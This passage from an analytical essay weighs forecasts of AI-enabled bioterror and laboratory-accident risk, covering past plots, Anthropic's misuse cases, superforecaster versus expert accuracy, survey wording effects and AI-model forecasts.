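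Amodei's argument depends heavily on how easy an attack becomes. A disturbed person who would act on an impulse may not spend months on a laboratory project, and most attempts would fail anyway. Forecasters therefore can't estimate the share of people who would try separately from the skill an attack requires. The low estimates of intent might still hold if an attack took a year of hard work even with AI, but if AI made it easy, the past behaviour of people who faced a much harder task would be a poor guide.

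### What past plots can show

Counts of past plots vary with the definition. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and 26 of the 130 succeeded in obtaining one. Individuals acting alone accounted for 48 of the biological attempts and ten of the successes. Another researcher, Seth Carus, found only 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of those cases they acquired them.

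Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She also lists four incidents that killed no one: an attempt to influence a local election with salmonella, a release of fruit flies against Californian crops and two attempts to send the poison ricin by post. Righetti finds few publicly known cases of terrorists who sought biological weapons for mass murder, and even those terrorists focused on agents that don't cause epidemics.

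The lack of attacks by capable people is weaker evidence about intent than it seems, because there may have been very few capable people. Two experts gave Olvera rough estimates of how many there are in the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities could misuse a viral genome, and that including the private sector might multiply the total by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, who thinks the laboratory work is harder and a long secret project more likely to be noticed, estimated 40 to 70 people in academia.

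Suppose 20,000 Americans have been capable of mounting an attack for 20 years, which makes 400,000 person-years. If none of them attacked, one can be 95% confident that the annual rate of attacks is below about 7.5 per million capable people. If only 50 people have been capable, the absence of attacks over the same period rules out only rates above about 3,000 per million. Both limits are far above the 0.3 attempts per million that Righetti assumes for biology PhDs. So someone who argues that almost nobody has been able to mount an attack can't also treat the lack of attacks as strong evidence that almost nobody wants to.

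Failed plots are more useful because they show what people wanted to do but lacked the skill to carry out. Righetti uses them as one of four kinds of evidence to estimate the rate of attempts, defining an attempt as at least a month's effort to make a virus as a weapon.

| Evidence | Attempts a year per million people | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic agent | About 0.01 for STEM graduates | A rough estimate |
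| Comparison with other violence, especially plots against US presidents | About 0.1 | A rough estimate |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share who turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 1 to 100 for biology PhDs, 0.01 to 100 for STEM graduates | Upper bound |

His final figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, lies between the two rough estimates. It is tiny compared with the US homicide rate of 50 to 80 per million people a year, but both rough estimates are uncertain. The lower one is based on the case reviewer's judgement that about two STEM graduates in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic agent if they could. Allowing only for chance, two cases are compatible with a true rate between about an eighth of that estimate and three and a half times it.

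The comparison with presidential assassinations looks weaker. Righetti divides 32 plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years, but the whole US population has lived roughly 20 billion person-years in that time, which would give a rate about fifty times lower. The smaller denominator makes sense only if the plots stand in for attempts by a much smaller group of people.

The top of the survey range is hard to believe. A rate of 100 per million would mean 2,000 attempts a year among the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's model. He suspects some respondents misunderstood the question.

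Official records probably omit many plots, though. US law doesn't require local police to report every ideologically motivated crime they stop. Righetti found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If records omit the same share of epidemic plots, the estimate of 0.01 per million should be about 0.3 per million.

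### What AI developers have seen

AI developers can see some of what people ask their models to do, evidence that historians of terrorism never had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish such evidence.

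One case involved a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third user had Claude draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified.

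Some headlines, such as Leong's (2026) *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, went further than the evidence. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Leong also reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said people rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon. Intent is hard to judge because the same experiments can help people prepare for a dangerous virus or create one. Even the scientists may not know the real purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

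Concealment is also ambiguous evidence of intent. The users hid their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their regions, so even a scientist with harmless aims would have had to do this to use it. The researcher in one toxin case also asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is harder to explain. That could indicate a weapons programme or ordinary secrecy about state-funded research.

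The cases also involve a different kind of intent from the one in Righetti's model. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers should not have access to such capable models. If he is right about the danger, it comes from government decisions and has little to do with the number of disturbed individuals per million people.

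None of the five notable cases Anthropic selected involves a lone person planning mass murder. This is only weak evidence that such users are rare, because nobody can calculate a rate of malicious intent from five selected cases, and a careful attacker would hide the purpose or use another company's model. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

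Counting suspicious users wouldn't show how many people are planning an attack either. Suppose a million biologists use a model, one is planning an attack, and a monitoring system flags that person and one in every thousand of the others. The system would flag about a thousand innocent researchers along with the one attacker. Developers would have to follow up flagged cases, perhaps with the police, to learn how many involved a real plan to cause harm. The cases Anthropic reported show that scientists at state-linked institutions want these models enough to get around access restrictions, but Anthropic says they are not evidence that Claude is making a biological attack imminent.

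### Accidents need no motive

If the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% baseline includes accidents, as its later survey explicitly does, some of that risk would remain even if nobody attempted an attack. The 2022 tournament gives some indication of how much. For events with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, the superforecasters' medians imply that accidents make up about a quarter of the risk, and the experts' medians imply about an eighth. If a quarter of the 0.3% came from accidents, a forecaster certain that nobody would attempt an attack should still estimate a risk of about 0.08%.

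As examples of accidents, Righetti lists an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, a suspected escape of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007 and, possibly, the 1977 influenza outbreak. Only the influenza spread around the world among people. If it did result from human error and killed more than 100,000 people, there has been one such epidemic in about 80 years, or 1.2% a year. One disputed case isn't enough to establish a rate, but it makes forecasts as low as 0.005% harder to defend. A quarter of respondents in the institute's later survey gave that figure or less. Doubts about whether people would attempt an attack can't justify such a forecast alone, because accidents on this scale would also have to be extremely rare.

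AI could also change the risk of accidents. If it helps more laboratories work on dangerous viruses, more of them could make a mistake, and Anthropic notes that the bird flu research it found could lead to a serious accident. AI might also help laboratories work more safely, and the baseline doesn't show which effect forecasters expected to be larger. Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the most important protection against AI-related biological risk is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. That ability would help whether an outbreak began with an attack, an accident or an infected animal.

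## Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Superforecasters came closer to predicting how little AI would help novices in a laboratory, and AI specialists came closer to predicting how fast AI would improve. Both questions bear on the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, but neither result is strong evidence about whether the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 is 0.3% rather than 3% or 0.03%.

The outcome in 2028 won't settle the question either. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic would hardly favour either forecast, because the first gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%. At a constant risk, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, if people could agree on how it started. Anyone choosing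 between experts and superforecasters therefore has to rely on how they did on other questions.

### The superforecasters' record

The main reason to trust superforecasters is their accuracy on events a few weeks or months away. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives recent examples from forecasts of US interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose these examples itself, but they are consistent with the group's results in the original tournament.

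Forecasters' habit of resisting dramatic news is useful on a subject that produces so many alarming headlines. But they can soon learn from their mistakes when they forecast the Fed's rate decisions, which come about eight times a year. They get no such practice with very rare events, and scoring hardly rewards them for telling one small probability from another. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast gets a penalty of almost zero. The first forecast is a hundred times the second, but the difference in penalty would be too small to notice in any tournament average.

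Active Site's laboratory trial is more relevant because it concerned both AI and biology. Superforecasters overestimated the novices' success less than biosecurity experts and virologists did. A third of the superforecasters were among the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results, compared with a sixth of the biosecurity experts and none of the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing definitive conclusions from a single noisy result.

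### The 2022 tournament, scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did on these questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

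| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

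The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so together they are probably worth little more than a single result as evidence. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would overstate the evidence, favouring the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one.

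The experts in this comparison were forecasting in their own field, so their advantage on AI questions doesn't carry over to biologists. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched a top virology team years before the biology and biosecurity experts in the 2025 study expected it to.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than other people do. In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. One-year forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate than the XPT's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, the cybersecurity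 test Cybench, it was 20 percentage points too low, partly because respondents hadn't extrapolated existing trends.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 XPT questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

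Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

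Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on both subjects, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. The same tendency would explain their smaller error on the laboratory trial, where AI made no measurable difference to the main result. If so, that success shows little about whether they understand AI and biology better than virologists do. On epidemics, the tendency would tend to keep their estimates near the historical rate, which is reasonable if laboratory skill improves as slowly as hydrogen production but too low if it improves as quickly as scores in mathematics.

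Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-changing quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that assumes no change would put the risk of an unprecedented epidemic at zero and score perfectly until one occurred. A good score on such questions may therefore reflect low forecasts as much as good judgement.

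FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. More questions can be scored in 2030, including one closer to biology, about the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. Both groups expected about two by then.

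### Two opposite errors

Forecasters expected AI to take longer to pass a written virology test than it did. This suggests that their baseline risk estimates are too low, because they gave too little weight to a world with capable AI. They also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did, which suggests that their estimates of the risk given capable AI are too high.

The imaginary forecaster from the discussion of baselines shows how these errors can offset each other. She gave AI a 10% chance of matching expert virologists, and estimated the risk at 1.5% with that skill and about 0.17% without it. If she thinks the skill itself is the danger, her estimate should now be 1.5%, unless she has also changed her mind about how much the skill matters. If the trial persuades her that the effect is only half as large as she thought, her estimate becomes about 0.8%. If she concludes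 that it is a tenth as large, her estimate returns to its original 0.3%.

The errors cancel exactly only in the last case, because the probability she gave to something that has now happened was ten times too low, and she then cuts her estimate of its effect tenfold. Her estimate could therefore stay at 0.3% despite two large revisions. Correcting only one of the errors gives a figure that is too high or too low.

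A tenfold cut may be reasonable for novices. The median forecaster expected LLMs to raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial researchers' later statistical estimate, applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, implies a gain of about two points, with a range from a loss of two to a gain of nine. So large a cut is much harder to justify for trained biologists, whom the trial didn't test.

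The second error may also be temporary. If forecasters are again underestimating how fast models improve, practical help could arrive sooner than they predicted after learning the trial's result. Parry and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that AI's benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### Putting numbers on very small risks

A forecaster who thinks clearly about the risk may still struggle to express it as a number. People tend to answer in round numbers, and near zero, neighbouring round numbers differ by large factors. Someone who finds 1% too high may choose 0.5% or 0.1%, and may have no evidence for preferring one to the other. Others may write 1% to mean "very unlikely". The interquartile range of 0.005% to 1% in Parry and colleagues' survey probably reflects some of this imprecision as well as real disagreement.

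A question's wording can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in X") than when they answered in percentages. The odds version also seems to have included examples of very rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, since many experts had already thought carefully about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. FRI could measure the effect by randomly assigning experts and superforecasters to one format or the other.

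The choice of average matters too. The table starts with five invented answers, then changes one at a time. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.11% |
| The same, but the highest is 20% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.14% |
| The same as the first row, but the lowest is 0.00001% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

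The median stays the same whether the most worried person raises their estimate or the least worried person says one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The mean more than triples in the first case but barely changes in the second. The geometric mean is sensitive to both high and low estimates, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

Which average to use depends on why you think the estimates differ. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the probability to use when calculating expected deaths. If all five are noisy estimates of the same number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is better. The median is the safest choice when some answers may be mistakes. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual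 forecasts.

A government weighing expected deaths should still want to know about the high answers. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median of 0.3% and upper quartile of 1% imply a mean of at least about 0.33%, even if nobody answered above 1%. If four of the 77 people had answered 10%, that minimum would rise to about 0.8%. But careless answers can raise a mean much more than they can lower it, because nobody can answer below zero. Someone who believes 0.01% might write 1% by slipping two decimal places. Publishing every answer anonymously would let readers choose which average to use. FRI says it is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

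### Who agreed to take part

About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members consider engineered pandemics one of the world's most important problems. The survey also found that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These figures cover all 80 experts, most of whom specialised in something other than biology.

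People who already feared a catastrophe were more likely to study the risk, so the experts probably gave higher estimates than other biologists or AI researchers would have. About half of the experts then dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

The figures don't show that the experts were wrong. Some may have joined the movement because they had studied the evidence and found it worrying, and going to a meetup is a weak sign of anyone's beliefs. Superforecasters were also a selected group, since they earned the title on short-range questions, many of which reward people who expect things to stay as they are. FRI could test how much the experts' affiliation matters by comparing those who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't, although there are too few biorisk experts for a useful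 comparison among them alone. The objection to the experts applies less to the 2025 study, whose experts came mostly from biology and biosecurity.

### A newer panel on AI and catastrophe

FRI now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The panel defines a catastrophe almost exactly as the XPT did. The 0.3% figure happens to match the baseline for a human-caused epidemic, but it covers several years, any way AI might cause the deaths, and a far higher death toll.

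LEAP is useful here mainly because it also covers the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates under two scenarios, a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant and a rapid one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median estimate of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. By 2050, the medians are 1% and 5%.

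An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1% if AI progress is rapid could not consistently think rapid progress more than 30% likely. If she came to think it 50% likely, her overall estimate would have to be at least 0.5%. So if the panel underestimates the pace of AI as the XPT's participants did, its overall estimate is too low even if its conditional estimates are right.

The two groups gave similarly high estimates for a much smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They cited deliberate human use of AI as a weapon less often, so these estimates are poor evidence about biological attacks.

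### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 FRI also began publishing forecasts made by AI models, on a dashboard called the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO). At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to AIRO (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts. The table compares the launch figures with the LEAP experts' answers to similar questions.

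| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | LEAP experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The dashboard's separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics can change every week, and they measure something different from the 0.3% in FRI's surveys. AIRO forecasts cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, which can reach a given severity level through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, whereas Parry and colleagues asked about a single outbreak and set the financial threshold at $1 trillion. A gap between the two numbers could therefore come from these definitions rather than from disagreement about biology.

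The case for trusting the models rests mostly on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Models can also answer hundreds of related questions without tiring, so FRI could test whether they are subject to the wording effects that make human answers hard to interpret.

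Cassi's system breaks each problem into smaller questions, gathers current information and combines several models, whereas AIRO chose its four models for their high scores on an index of general capability, not for their forecasting results. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among four people with different training. But they disagree quite a lot. Opus 5 gave a 1.5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

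Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters, objecting that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. FRI acknowledges that its adjustment for the old baseline grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, concludes that nobody has yet tested them rigorously enough to rule out statistical noise or the possibility that a model had seen the answers.

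Models may also be copying the market prices they are shown. Good Judgment points to FRI's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, whose median was one of the two that came closest.

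Models have no comparably reliable market price to copy for human-caused epidemics. But a model that searches for the probability of such an epidemic will probably find FRI's 0.3%, along with arguments about whether it should now be 1.5%. If the model answers 0.3%, it adds little to what the 46 experts said. AIRO's models list the key sources they relied on, so readers can at least check whether a forecast draws on newer evidence or mostly repeats the surveys.
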